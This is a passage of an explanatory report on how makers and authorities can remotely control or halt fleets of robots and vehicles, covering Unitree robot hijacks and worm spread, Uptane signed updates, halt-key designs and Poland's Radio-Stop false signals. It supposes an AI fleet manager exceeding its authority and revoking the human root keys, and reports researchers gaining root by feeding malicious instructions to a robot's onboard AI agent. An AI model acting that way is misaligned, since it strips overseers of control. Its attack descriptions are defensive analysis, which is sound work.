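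The three cases support only part of this argument. DJI and SharkNinja repaired their flaws on their own servers, so they did not have to log in to anyone's vacuum. Yarbo needs to change the software on its mowers, but it can do that through the update channel. None of these repairs required a permanent log-in with root access, and Yarbo's log-in of that kind was one of the flaws it had to repair.

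Critics object that the maker's staff can use the same access to look into people's homes. DJI pointed out that it stores data from Romos in Europe and elsewhere on servers in the United States. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, told The Verge that storing data there does not prevent employees in China from reading it. A maker can also use its access against the owner. Williams (2025), on the technology site Hackaday, describes a robot vacuum that repeatedly failed at home but worked whenever the service centre tested it. The owner found that after the vacuum stopped reporting data to its maker, someone had deliberately sent a command to disable it. The case involved only one machine, but it shows that a manufacturer can remotely halt a household robot against its owner's wishes. A manufacturer would have to do the same to stop an owner who was misusing a fleet.

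Yarbo has proposed a compromise in which owners would approve each remote session in the app, see when one is under way, read a log of past sessions and be able to withdraw their consent. This would suit diagnostics, where an engineer can wait for an answer, but in an emergency a maker that had to ask 11,000 owners for permission would stop only the mowers of those who replied. The maker could exempt halt-only orders from the consent requirement, just as it could exempt reversible halts from a cap on commands.

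## Walking robots taken over by short-range radio, 2025 and 2026

DJI and SharkNinja could repair their vacuums' flaws on their own servers because an intruder's orders had to pass through them. Unitree, a Chinese maker of four-legged and humanoid robots, sells machines that also receive signals directly from nearby devices over short-range radio. Between September 2025 and August 2026, three groups of researchers showed that a stranger could use this radio to take over a Unitree robot. Some of them warned that a hijacked robot could then take over others nearby. A rogue fleet could grow this way without the intruder capturing the operator's command channel.

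### UniPwn, September 2025

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris, who later took over Yarbo's mowers, and Kevin Finisterre published an attack they called UniPwn. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes it as the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knows of. The attack works on Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 and its humanoid G1 and H1. All four share firmware, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws.

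To connect a new robot to Wi-Fi, the owner's phone sends it the network's name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. The robot encrypts this exchange, but Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports that every G1 and several other models had the same key built in. Makris had already published the keys in July. The robot treated any sender with the shared key as authorised, so anyone who had looked it up would be accepted. The set-up software also failed to separate the data it received from commands, which let a stranger run their own program with root access.

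Makris and Finisterre first wrote to Unitree in May. The company stopped answering in July, and they published before it released a fix. On 29 September Unitree announced that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon.

It is unclear how many robots received them. Posch (2026), in *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs*, shows an image from the video maker Benn Jordan of commands running on a Unitree robot through its Wi-Fi password. This suggests that some robots still had the flaw, or a similar one, about eight months after the announcement. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one robot, which may have been running old firmware.

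### The assessment presented in Hamburg, December 2025

Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented a broader study at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hacker conference. According to the Chaos Computer Club's summary of their talk, *Skynet Starter Kit*, an attacker close to a robot can hijack it through flaws in its short-range radio. Heise online's *39C3* reports that Qu works for the Chinese security company Darknavy and that the three researchers put sales of the G1 at over 50,000.

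The Chaos Computer Club's programme lists flaws the researchers found in Bluetooth, in a second kind of radio called LoRa, in the robots' live video and data link, and in Unitree's cloud management services. The cloud flaw let them remotely take over "any Unitree G1 robot connected to the Internet". As with the Romo vacuums, "any" is presumably an inference from tests on a few machines. If that inference is correct, an attacker could have built a large rogue fleet from one location, without robots having to infect each other.

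The researchers also gained root access another way, by feeding malicious instructions to the robot's onboard AI agent. They altered Unitree's software on consumer models such as the G1 AIR to unlock movements the company had forbidden. An owner could do the same, so a maker can't rely on software limits to restrain someone who has the robot and wants to misuse it.

It is unclear what Unitree did about the cloud flaw. Five months after the talk, another researcher found that one of the company's cloud services did not check who owned a robot. This may have been the same flaw or a different one.

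### UniBLEed, August 2026

The researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on Unitree's G1 humanoid robot and published his attack, UniBLEed, on 27 August 2026. It affects the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model from the plain G1. *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), in the Russian security magazine Xakep, reports that the flaws affect firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 and that he reproduced them on four robots. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed the attack on Unitree's other robots, although some accounts say it works on any G1.

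The design was more secure than the one UniPwn had broken, because the attacker now needed a key specific to the robot. A nearby device could request this key without pairing, but the robot sent it in encrypted form, and only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it. However, the cloud decrypted the key for anyone with a free Unitree account without checking whether that account owned the robot, much as DJI's servers had accepted one owner's token for thousands of vacuums. With the key, an attacker could exploit further programming errors to gain root access to the computer that runs the robot's motors, cameras and speakers. Laflamme also found a separate way to gain root access over the robot's local network.

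Unitree handled Laflamme's report far better than the one from Makris and Finisterre. According to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), the company added the missing ownership check to its cloud within about two months and paid Laflamme a $5,000 reward. Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal.

The flaws in the robots themselves took longer to fix. When Laflamme published, no firmware version was confirmed to fix them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it is said to block the attack, though Laflamme has not checked. The cloud fix is also incomplete, because someone who collected a robot's key before July may still be able to use it. Replacing the old keys would prevent this.

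### Are the flaws "wormable"?

A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine without human help, and a flaw is wormable if a worm could spread through it. Makris and Finisterre called UniPwn wormable. They said an infected robot could scan for other Unitree robots in Bluetooth range and compromise them automatically, "creating a robot botnet that spreads without user intervention". A botnet is a group of compromised devices under one hidden controller. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) makes the stronger claim that UniBLEed can pass from each G1 to the next "indefinitely".

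Laflamme's evidence for this is one test with two robots in one room, in which an infected G1 infected another. A worm also needs the second robot to infect a third, and so on, which this test could not show. The second robot presumably ran the same software as the first, so further spread is plausible, but the spread could still stop for practical reasons, such as a robot being switched off or running different firmware.

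A larger demonstration may have taken place in Shanghai in late 2025. In *How to break a robot*, a paper from an investment firm, Nayler (2026) reports that researchers at a conference there took over a G1 and made it hit a mannequin on the head, and that the same exploit then spread to other robots nearby. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* also lists wireless infection of nearby robots among the attacks researchers have demonstrated. Neither source describes a worm spreading among robots in ordinary use.

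TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* is sceptical of the claim about UniPwn. It argues that real spread would depend on how far apart the robots are, how their owners configure them, how much their firmware varies and how quickly the maker patches them. These conditions matter because a worm needs a minimum number of new victims to keep going. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for diseases:

new infections per infected robot = robots it would reach × share unpatched

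If the result is below one, each round of infection is on average smaller than the last, and the spread dies out. If it is above one, the rounds grow until the worm runs out of robots to infect. If each infected robot would reach four others, the result is below one when fewer than a quarter are unpatched, so the owners must have patched more than 75%. The threshold is 50% with two contacts, 90% with ten and 95% with twenty.

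Patching slightly more robots than the threshold requires can still allow a sizeable outbreak. With four contacts per robot and 80% patched, each infected robot infects 0.8 others on average, and one initial infection leads to about five in total. At 76% patched, the average is 0.96 and the expected total is 25. At 50%, below the threshold, each infected robot infects two others on average, and the tenth round alone would add about 1,000 robots if that many were within reach.

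The number of contacts is the least certain part of the calculation. If a university has a single G1 and no other Unitree robot in the building, the number is zero and the worm stops there, whatever firmware the robot runs. In a warehouse with dozens of robots, the number could be high. An intruder could also make a hijacked robot walk around to find more robots to infect. The number falls if an infected robot is active for less time, for example because it is switched off at night.

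The patched share is easy to overestimate. Each owner patches their own robots, so unpatched ones tend to be in the same place. If 90% of all G1s are patched but one company has patched none of its 50, a worm can still spread through the whole building. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* also notes that the patch for a flaw in another maker's factory robots, those of Universal Robots, "does nothing until someone actually installs it". Unitree's version 1.5.5.0 therefore counts in the calculation only where an owner has installed it, and only if it works.

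The two attacks also differ in whether the maker can interrupt the spread remotely. UniPwn needed no server because every robot already contained the shared key. A worm built on it could have spread between robots with no internet connection, and Unitree could have stopped it only by getting new firmware onto them. The spread Laflamme demonstrated relied on Unitree's cloud to unlock the next robot's key. According to The Hacker News, the ownership check blocked that exact method for both patched and unpatched robots. However, closing the cloud route does not help robots that are already infected.

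### Firmware that refuses repair

Makris warned in IEEE Spectrum that an intruder who gained root access through UniPwn could plant a program in the robot's start-up routine and disable the installation of new firmware without the owner noticing. That would hinder an owner trying to stop a rogue fleet with an update. Root access makes this possible because the program that installs updates is itself software on the robot. Makris did not claim to have seen anyone do this, and the attack he and Finisterre published as proof only restarts the robot.

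An update would then protect uninfected robots but not repair infected ones. Suppose a worm has infected 30 robots in a fleet of 100 when the maker releases a patch. The other 70 install it, which stops the worm from spreading. The altered software on the 30 infected robots blocks the patch, though it may still report the new version number, so the intruder keeps control of them.

If hijacked robots reject updates, the operator also can't stop them by sending firmware that does nothing except keep the motors off. Someone then has to go to each robot, cut its power, and either replace its storage or rewrite it by a route that the altered software does not control. Viasat replaced many of its modems after the KA-SAT attack for a similar reason. Unlike modems, hijacked robots may have walked away and need to be found first.

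Speed therefore matters more than it would with an ordinary software fault. The owner only has to download a patch if it arrives before the worm, but someone may have to visit every infected robot if it arrives later. Recorded Future advises companies to have a credible plan for continuing operations if they have to take a fleet offline. Such a plan makes an early halt more likely, because a manager who knows how the work will get done without the robots has less reason to wait for certainty.

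Secure boot, which checks the firmware at every start, is the main technical defence, provided that software cannot change the key it uses. An infected robot would then fail to start, which is a safe failure for a machine that can stand or sit while its motors are off. (A signature check on updates alone is not enough, since an intruder with root access can remove the program that does the checking.)

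Secure boot can stop careful owners from protecting their own robots. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the security firm Alias Robotics, advised people with Unitree robots to connect them only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to disable Bluetooth, and added that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real". A robot that runs only its maker's firmware would shut out owners who hack it for this reason, along with intruders. Those owners would then depend on the maker to fix its flaws, and in the summer of 2025 Unitree was not answering its mail. A maker could reduce this problem by including a switch that turns the radio off.

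### A robot dog whose emergency stop was open to outsiders

Ghost Robotics has had problems similar to Unitree's. On 27 July 2026 Spain's cyber security agency, INCIBE, published *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory on three flaws in a rugged four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. All three involve version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app.

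The first flaw is a missing log-in, which lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network watch its cameras, steer it and send it commands, including the emergency stop. The second lets an intruder with a modified app join a session unnoticed by the rightful operator, who is at the controls. The third lets an intruder on the local network alter messages between operator and robot, disconnect the operator's controller and keep the operator from regaining control.

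An emergency stop that needs no log-in has some merit, because a bystander in danger has no password and a wrongly halted robot usually does less harm than one that nobody can halt. But the Vision 60 let strangers steer it as well as stop it. A safer design would require proof of identity for every command that moves the robot and less proof for a command that halts it. The owner would have to accept that intruders could stop a patrol.

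The lock-out is the greater problem for anyone trying to stop a hijacked Vision 60, because the operator's stop order never reaches the robot. The operator needs a second path that does not use the same network. The Vision 60 can connect by mobile network as well as by Wi-Fi, according to ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025), which records an earlier flaw in the same robot, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. A mobile link could serve as the second path if it had its own authentication and the intruder had not already changed the robot's settings.

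INCIBE reported no solution at the time, and Modern Robotics & A.I. could not identify one in early December. The danger is more limited than in Unitree's case because the attacker must be on the robot's own network, and the advisory describes no spread from one robot to another. INCIBE lists no known exploitation of any of the three flaws.

### Counting published flaws

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports on its first analysis, which covers flaws disclosed up to 16 November. Of 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, and only eight describe flaws that require someone to touch the hardware.

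The database has 255 records specific to robots. In 167 (65.5%), an attacker can act over a network without logging in or relying on a mistake by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety, but stresses that this is its own assessment and that the records are not proven attacks.

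The low rate of confirmed fixes fits the Unitree and Ghost Robotics cases, but it doesn't mean that half of the flaws remain open. A maker may repair a flaw without announcing it, or announce a repair that nobody outside the company has tested. UniBLEed could be recorded as fixed or unfixed, depending on whether whoever fills in the record accepts an unchecked report about version 1.5.5.0.

The number of reported flaws also does not show which robots are least secure. Mayoral-Vilches says that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. A maker whose robots cost far more, or that leases them under contracts forbidding such tests, may have no reported flaws only because nobody has looked for them.

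Counts of robot vulnerabilities also depend on what each database treats as an entry. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* lists four entries for UniPwn, with severity scores between 4.7 and 8.2 out of 10. None is rated "critical", which requires a score of at least 9, although together the flaws gave an attacker complete control. An older collection, described in Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, separates weaknesses from vulnerabilities and recorded 236 weaknesses in the robot software ROS 2 alone, almost as many as the new database has for all robots. One record may also cover a laboratory prototype while another covers tens of thousands of humanoids, so a count of records gives little idea of how many machines an intruder could reach.

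The security firm VicOne helped to build the database of flaws and also helps to find them. The researchers behind its Lab R7 organise the community's hacking village, according to the group's entry on CTFtime. The firm also takes part in the official scheme for registering flaws, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers robots and other AI systems that control physical behaviour. This work gives VicOne useful expertise and an interest in showing that the problem is large.

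The totals will probably rise even if robots become no less secure, because searching for flaws has become easier. IOActive (2026) describes tests in which an AI agent looked for flaws in consumer robots with only the product's name and access to the machine, without documentation or earlier research. This work used to require a specialist who knew how robots are built. It now requires much less expertise, both for attackers and for the researchers who fill these databases.

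## Signed vehicle updates: the Uptane standard and its tests

In July 2015 two American security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, used a laptop in Miller's home to take over a Jeep Cherokee on a motorway near St Louis. The driver, a journalist who had agreed to the test, lost power to the wheels in traffic. The researchers had reached the car's entertainment system over its mobile connection. That system could not command the engine or brakes, but a chip beside it could, so they replaced the chip's firmware with their own version. This worked because the chip did not check who had approved the new firmware.

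Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, recalled 1.4 million vehicles and posted USB sticks with corrected software to their owners. (Mahmood, Nguyen and Shaikh (2022), in *Systematic threat assessment and security testing of automotive over-the-air (OTA) updates*, credit the recall to Karl Koscher's team, whose study of car security came out five years earlier.) Sprint, the mobile carrier that connected the cars, blocked the traffic the attack had used. This closed the remote route to every car at once, including those whose owners never plugged in the stick. A carrier can cut off a fleet without holding any of its cryptographic keys, but it cannot repair the cars. The Jeep's chip would still have accepted unapproved firmware from anyone who found another way in.

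Uptane, the standard for vehicle updates, closes this second gap by having a car's computers check every update before installing it. Developers are building it into Automotive Grade Linux, a software platform whose users include Toyota, Ford and Mercedes.

### Two repositories and four signing roles

A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, which run parts such as the brakes, engine and locks. Under Uptane, one of them, the primary, communicates with the maker's servers and passes updates to the others, the secondaries. The maker runs two servers. The image repository stores the software together with signed descriptions of it. People control this server and change it fairly rarely. The director repository automatically selects the software each car should install, using a private database of every vehicle and its control units.

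Each repository has four signing roles, each with its own keys. The root role signs the list of valid keys for all four roles and sets how many signatures each role needs. The targets role signs a description of each piece of software, with its name, size and hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The snapshot role signs a list of the current version numbers of these descriptions, and the timestamp role signs a brief notice identifying the latest snapshot. Every signed file carries an expiry date and a version number. On the image repository, a carmaker can also delegate part of the targets role, for example by letting a brake supplier sign the software for its brake units.

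An update begins when the primary sends the director a signed report of the software each unit is running. The director compares the report with its database, works out which new versions the car needs and which of them are compatible, and signs instructions specifying which unit gets each piece of software. The primary gets the current time from a secure source, checks the four signed files from the director and the four from the image repository, and compares the two descriptions of the software. If the descriptions match, it downloads the software, checks the hash and passes the software on. Each secondary makes its own checks before it installs anything, and reports the result.

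The standard calls this comparison of both repositories full verification, and the primary must always perform it. A secondary should too, but it may use partial verification if its processor is too weak. Partial verification checks only the time and the director's targets file. If someone steals the director's keys, a unit with full verification still refuses software that the image repository has not approved, but a unit with partial verification installs whatever the thief has signed if the thief can get it past the primary, for instance by breaking into the car's internal network.

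### Forged, old, withheld and mismatched updates

A forged update fails the signature check because the intruder lacks the keys. If the intruder alters a genuine update instead, its hash no longer matches the signed description.

Old updates are harder to catch because their signatures are real. In a rollback attack, an intruder offers a car an earlier version with a flaw that the maker has since fixed. The control unit prevents this by rejecting any signed file with a lower version number than the one it already has. The software can also carry its own release counter, which protects units with full verification even if the intruder controls the director. Because of the counter, if a new release turns out to be faulty, the maker can't resend the previous one and has to reissue the old code under a new number.

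In a freeze attack, the intruder withholds an update by repeatedly sending the last genuine files, so the car finds nothing new. Expiry dates limit how long this works. If the timestamp file is valid for one day, the car will reject it on the second day and report a possible attack, but it will still lack the update. Signing does not stop an intruder from blocking the connection, which can keep a car on its old software for as long as the block lasts.

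Updates can also be genuine and current but incompatible, such as new brake software alongside an old version of the stability control that relies on it. The snapshot file records which versions the maker released together, which prevents an intruder from combining mismatched ones. The director also checks for conflicts before it sends instructions, and a hardware identifier in the description keeps a unit from installing software meant for another model.

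### Two keys out of three

Uptane lets the maker decide how many keys a role has and how many of them must sign. Suppose a maker keeps three root keys, in Detroit, Turin and Tokyo, and requires two signatures. A thief who copies only the Turin key cannot sign anything the cars will accept. The maker then uses the Detroit and Tokyo keys to sign a new key list, version 8, in which a fresh key replaces the stolen one. A car that has version 7 accepts version 8 only if two keys on the old list and two on the new list have signed it. The Detroit and Tokyo keys are on both lists, so their two signatures are enough. If the car has been offline and the current list is version 10, it must load versions 8, 9 and 10 in turn and check each against the one before.

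The choice of threshold is a compromise between theft and delay. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that a thief obtains at least two is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%

A single key would leave the full 5% risk. Requiring all three signatures would cut the risk to about 0.01%, but one missing person could then block an urgent update. If each key holder is unreachable 5% of the time, a maker that needs all three signatures would be unable to sign about 14% of the time, compared with 0.7% if it needs any two. These figures assume that the keys are independent, so they would not apply to three keys kept in the same safe, which offer little more protection than one.

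A thief who obtains two root keys can sign a new list containing only the thief's own keys. Cars that receive this list will reject the maker's updates from then on, much as hijacked robots can block repairs. If the maker loses two of its keys, it also can't change the list and would have to replace it in each car by hand.

### The formal analysis of 2024

Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, tested Uptane's design in a mathematical model of a car with one primary and two secondaries. One program worked out which messages an attacker could forge or repeat with a given set of keys. A second program then searched for a sequence of events that would break any of eight security properties, for example that no unit accepts software written by an attacker or goes back to an older version. The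 team tested the properties under nine threat models, ranging from no attacker to one who holds the root keys or has compromised the suppliers. The analysis concentrated on secondaries that perform only partial verification.

With no attacker, all eight properties held. An attacker who controls the car's outside connection but has no keys could not make a secondary accept hostile, outdated or incompatible software, but could still freeze updates and send the director old reports. An attacker inside the car's network could also leave the car's units with mismatched software by letting one update through and blocking another. The search did not determine whether this attacker could roll software back or install software meant for other hardware.

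The picture changes once an attacker inside the car also has the director's keys. Seven of the eight properties then fail, including the one against hostile software. (The paper's tallies disagree: its text reports 14 proofs and six searches that ran out of time, but its table of results shows 25 and three. This does not affect which properties failed.)

Lorch and colleagues found eleven weaknesses and count six of them as new. Three of the six appear to be known attacks that need a less powerful attacker than previously thought. For instance, earlier work had found the freeze attack possible only with stolen keys, but Lorch and colleagues used the model to show that it needs none. The attacker blocks the message that gives the car the time. The control unit may then keep using the last time it verified, when the old files had not yet expired. According to one passage in the deployment guidance,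 the primary should continue without a valid time, but according to another, all units should stop.

Another weakness concerns the car's reports to the director. Each report contains a number that the car should use only once, so that the director can detect a repeat. But if an attacker intercepts a report before it arrives and sends it later, the director accepts it because it has not received that number before. The director may then choose updates for software that the car no longer runs. A further weakness allows a rollback without stolen keys if the maker has left out two optional version numbers.

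Uptane's maintainers confirmed the findings and addressed both report attacks in version 2.1. The freeze attack remained an open issue when the paper appeared, and version 2.1.0 still lets a unit rely on "the most recent securely attested time".

None of the attacks requires any of the maker's signing keys except the director's. The director signs instructions automatically, so its keys must be kept on an online server, while the image repository's keys can stay offline. Partial verification therefore relies entirely on the keys that are easiest to steal. A maker can avoid this by giving the brake and steering units processors that can do full verification, which adds some cost to each car.

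### Working code and legal duties

An implementation of Uptane can be flawed even if the design is sound. Lorch and colleagues report that the version of Uptane in Automotive Grade Linux left out parts of the verification. Mahmood and colleagues attacked a reference implementation with tests they generated from diagrams of possible attacks. It withstood many of them but was vulnerable to eavesdropping and to denial of service, in which an attacker overloads or blocks a system. That implementation is now obsolete, so the result is weak evidence about the cars on sale today.

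Despite its title, *An Empirical Study on the Security of the Uptane Standard* (Visalom, Antoci and colleagues, 2025) reviews documents and leaves the practical attack for future work. It recommends the open-source system ota-community-edition as the best available for such tests, and criticises how few alternatives there are. There is therefore little public evidence of how well current products apply the standard.

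The law requires some of the same protections without prescribing Uptane. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers updates to cars, lorries, buses, trailers and farm vehicles. To have a vehicle type approved, the maker must show that it protects the authenticity and integrity of its updates and tracks which software its vehicles run. If an installation fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software or enter a safe state. If driving during an installation would be unsafe, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle until the installation ends. A companion rule, No. 155, covers cyber security more broadly.

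The European Union has applied both rules to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States does not use the UN approval system. Neither rule covers pavement delivery robots or drones. An approval authority can stop a maker from selling a vehicle by refusing or withdrawing approval, but it does not receive a key to stop vehicles already on the road.

### What a signature cannot show

A signature shows who approved an update, but not whether the update is safe. Uptane expressly excludes malicious code inside an approved package and attacks on the systems that build the software. If an intruder alters the code before the maker signs it, the update will pass all the car's checks. The risk is considerable because makers build their software from many outside components. In *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles*, Haque, Erfan and colleagues (2025) cite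 a study that found 4,669 malicious files in PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and report that three quarters of the affected packages had reached users' projects. Uptane can be used with in-toto, which records and signs each step in building a program. This makes tampering between steps easier to detect, but it does not help if the approved code was faulty from the start.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, mistakenly sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon protection software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. No intruder was involved. CrowdStrike had made the file itself and sent it through its usual channel, after an error in its checking program let the file pass. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that could not start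 were unable to fetch the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. It took about ten days to bring 99% of the affected software back online.

Staged release would have limited the damage. The maker sends an update to a small group of machines, waits to see whether they keep working, and only then sends it to more. CrowdStrike already did this for new versions of its main program, but it sent configuration files of this kind to all its customers at once. It has since begun to stage those too. The maker of a fleet of 2,000 delivery robots might update 20, wait an hour, update another 200, wait again and then update the rest. A fault that stops a robot immediately would then disable only 20.

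The method works less well against faults that take time to appear. An update that makes robots fail only in freezing weather will pass every stage if it is released in June, and so will malicious code set to start at a later date. Waiting between stages is also risky when the update repairs a dangerous flaw. While a worm is spreading, each hour of delay leaves most of the fleet open to infection, so a maker needs a faster schedule for emergencies and someone with the authority to choose it.

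A maker using Uptane would naturally set the stages of an update in the director, which selects the software for each vehicle. The vehicles cannot check whether the director is following the stages, so an intruder who controls the director could skip them and send an update to every vehicle at once. To prevent this, the maker would have to enforce the stages on a separate system, as with the cap on commands that might have slowed the KA-SAT attack.

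### Who can halt a signed fleet

The maker can also halt its fleet through the update system by signing a version of the software that keeps the motors off and having the director assign it to every vehicle. This is slow, because Uptane recommends installing an update only when conditions are safe, such as when the car is parked. The update would keep a parked robotaxi from leaving, but to stop one in traffic the maker needs to send a signed order over the command channel.

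Full verification adds another delay, because both repositories have to approve the halting software. If the image repository's keys are in safes in different cities, someone has to reach the people who can open them. The maker can avoid this delay by approving the software in advance and storing it in the image repository, so that the director can assign it in an emergency without a new approval from the image repository. But anyone who steals the director's online keys can then halt the fleet, although they still could not install software the maker had not approved on units with full verification.

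Signed updates lock out everyone without the keys, including the authorities. A court or road agency can order the maker to halt its vehicles, but the vehicles will reject any update the agency signs with its own keys, because they cannot distinguish a lawful outsider from an intruder. Some botnets sign their commands and shut out the police in the same way. The lock-out hardly matters while the maker cooperates, but it becomes a serious problem if the maker is misusing the fleet, has gone bankrupt, or is in a country that ignores the order.

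If an AI manages the fleet and exceeds its authority, what it can do depends largely on which keys it can use. With only the director's keys, it could withhold updates and choose among versions that people had already approved, but it could not put new software on units with full verification. The people who hold the root keys offline could sign a new list that revokes the director's keys. They would regain control if the list reached the vehicles and the vehicles still ran the genuine checking software. An AI that could also use the root keys could revoke those people's keys. A maker that lets an AI run its releases therefore has good reason to keep the root and image keys where no software can reach them.

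### Keys in reserve

A state that wants to be able to halt a fleet without the maker's help needs a reserve key that the vehicles recognise before the emergency. The simplest arrangement is for the maker to deposit a copy of its signing keys with an authority, which works with vehicles already on the road. But whoever has the copy can install anything, including software that listens to passengers or weakens the brakes. Each copy also increases the risk of theft. If a maker must give a full set of keys to each of the 30 countries where it sells, and each set has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 26%.

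Dividing the keys would prevent any one party from holding such power. The maker, the authority and an independent trustee could each hold one of three root keys, and any two of them would have to sign a change to the key list. The maker would still sign routine updates alone, with its own targets keys. If the maker refused to halt a dangerous fleet, the authority and the trustee could replace its keys. But they would then have to produce working software for vehicles they did not design, which could take weeks. They could also take over a fleet whose maker had done nothing wrong.

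A sealed order would give the authority much less power. The maker would sign a halt order in advance and deposit it, so the authority could send that order but could not sign anything else. Like any signed file, the order should have an expiry date, or a stolen copy would be dangerous for as long as the vehicles were in use. The maker would then have to renew it regularly, and a maker that no longer wanted to be stopped could let it expire. If orders were valid for 90 days, the authority would have at most 90 days to act, and it should treat a missed renewal as a warning.

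The maker could instead build a second public key into each vehicle that is valid only for orders to stop safely and stay there, or to resume. Several public bodies could hold the matching private keys, with two out of three needed to sign. A thief who obtained enough of these keys could stop the fleet but could not change its software, and the bodies could release the vehicles once they had replaced the stolen keys. This seems the best of the four arrangements, because it gives outsiders little more power than its purpose requires.

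The halt key also has drawbacks. The maker has to include it before selling the vehicle or add it in a later update, which a hostile maker will not do. A government could use the key to strand its opponents, and requiring a second signature offers little protection if the same government controls all three bodies. Stopping thousands of vehicles at once can also block roads that ambulances need. An intruder who has replaced a vehicle's software can remove the halt key too, unless a separate chip checks the halt order and cuts the power.

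## Railway stop signals that anyone could send

The halt key proposed for vehicles would let only a few public bodies stop a fleet. Poland's railways have long used a stop signal, called Radio-Stop, that anyone can send. It uses the ordinary train radio and triggers the emergency brake of every train in range. The signal is not encrypted, and the receiver does not check who sent it. In August 2023, unauthorised people used it to halt dozens of trains.

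### Five days in August 2023

The interference began around Szczecin, in north-west Poland, on Friday 25 August. *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*, from the Ukrainian transport news site CFTS, reports that it started at about 23:30 and halted over 20 trains. Traffic resumed at around 02:00. Between the stop signals, the sender reportedly played the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin.

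On Sunday morning two men allegedly sent the signal three times in the north-eastern region of Podlaskie. Newswav's *Unidentified assailants use radio signals to halt Polish trains* reports that the signals halted five passenger trains and one freight train. Police arrested the men, aged 24 and 29, at a flat in Białystok that afternoon. According to the English-language news site Notes from Poland (2023), prosecutors charged them with spreading fear and endangering land traffic, which carries up to eight years in prison. One was a police officer. His force suspended and later dismissed him, the Polish railway bulletin Z Biegiem Szyn reports.

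The false signals continued after the arrests. By 1 p.m. on Tuesday 29 August they had halted another 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023). Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) put the weekend total at nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed.

Government officials suspected an attempt to unsettle the country. Deputy interior minister Paweł Szefernaker pointed to the war in Ukraine and the parliamentary election due on 15 October. The railways were also the main route for Western military aid to Ukraine. Stanisław Żaryn, spokesman for the security services, said that many recent incidents might be Russian operations, though he saw no reason for panic. The Polish security site Niebezpiecznik thought the incidents were most likely pranks. It argued that nobody had hacked anything,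 because the signal needs no authentication and the instructions for producing it are public.

Niebezpiecznik's argument shows that a prankster could have sent the signals, but a saboteur could use an open signal just as easily. The arrests do not settle the question either, because prosecutors charged the two men only over Sunday's signals, and Szczecin is at the other end of the country from Białystok. But the record of earlier years makes pranksters the more likely source of most of the signals.

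### Nearly 2,000 false signals

According to Z Biegiem Szyn, Poland's rail regulator had for years counted about 500 false Radio-Stop signals annually and classed them as hooliganism, along with throwing stones at trains. *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei* (2024), a report by the Polish audit office (NIK) on how the railways handle crises, gives exact figures. The last column of the table shows the average delay per signal.

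| Period | False signals | Train delays (minutes) | Minutes per signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 488 | 495 | 1.0 |
| 2021 | 440 | 1,785 | 4.1 |
| 2022 | 482 | 560 | 1.2 |
| January to September 2023 | 561 | 1,494 | 2.7 |

There were about 200 more false signals in the first nine months of 2023 than the roughly 360 there would have been at the 2022 rate. The August wave and its imitators may account for some of the increase, but NIK gives no monthly figures.

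NIK's total delay for those nine months is surprisingly small. If 20 trains near Szczecin had each waited two and a half hours, they alone would have lost 3,000 minutes, twice that total. Presumably most of them moved on much sooner, or the figures leave out part of the delay.

On 17 March 2022, a time-handling error in traffic-control software from the railway's regular supplier disrupted most of the network. The railways cancelled 457 trains, and delays to others totalled 128,579 minutes, about 30 times the delay from all 1,971 false signals together.

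PKP PLK, the state company that runs the tracks, said in August 2023 that misuse of Radio-Stop did not affect safety, because the system is separate from traffic control. The signals behind a halted train therefore still work and keep other trains away, a protection that a car stopped in a traffic lane lacks. NIK, however, writes that false signals can lead to dangerous situations. In December 2023, after years of such cases, PKP PLK itself added transmissions from outsiders' equipment to its register of hazards.

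### The replacement radio in 2026

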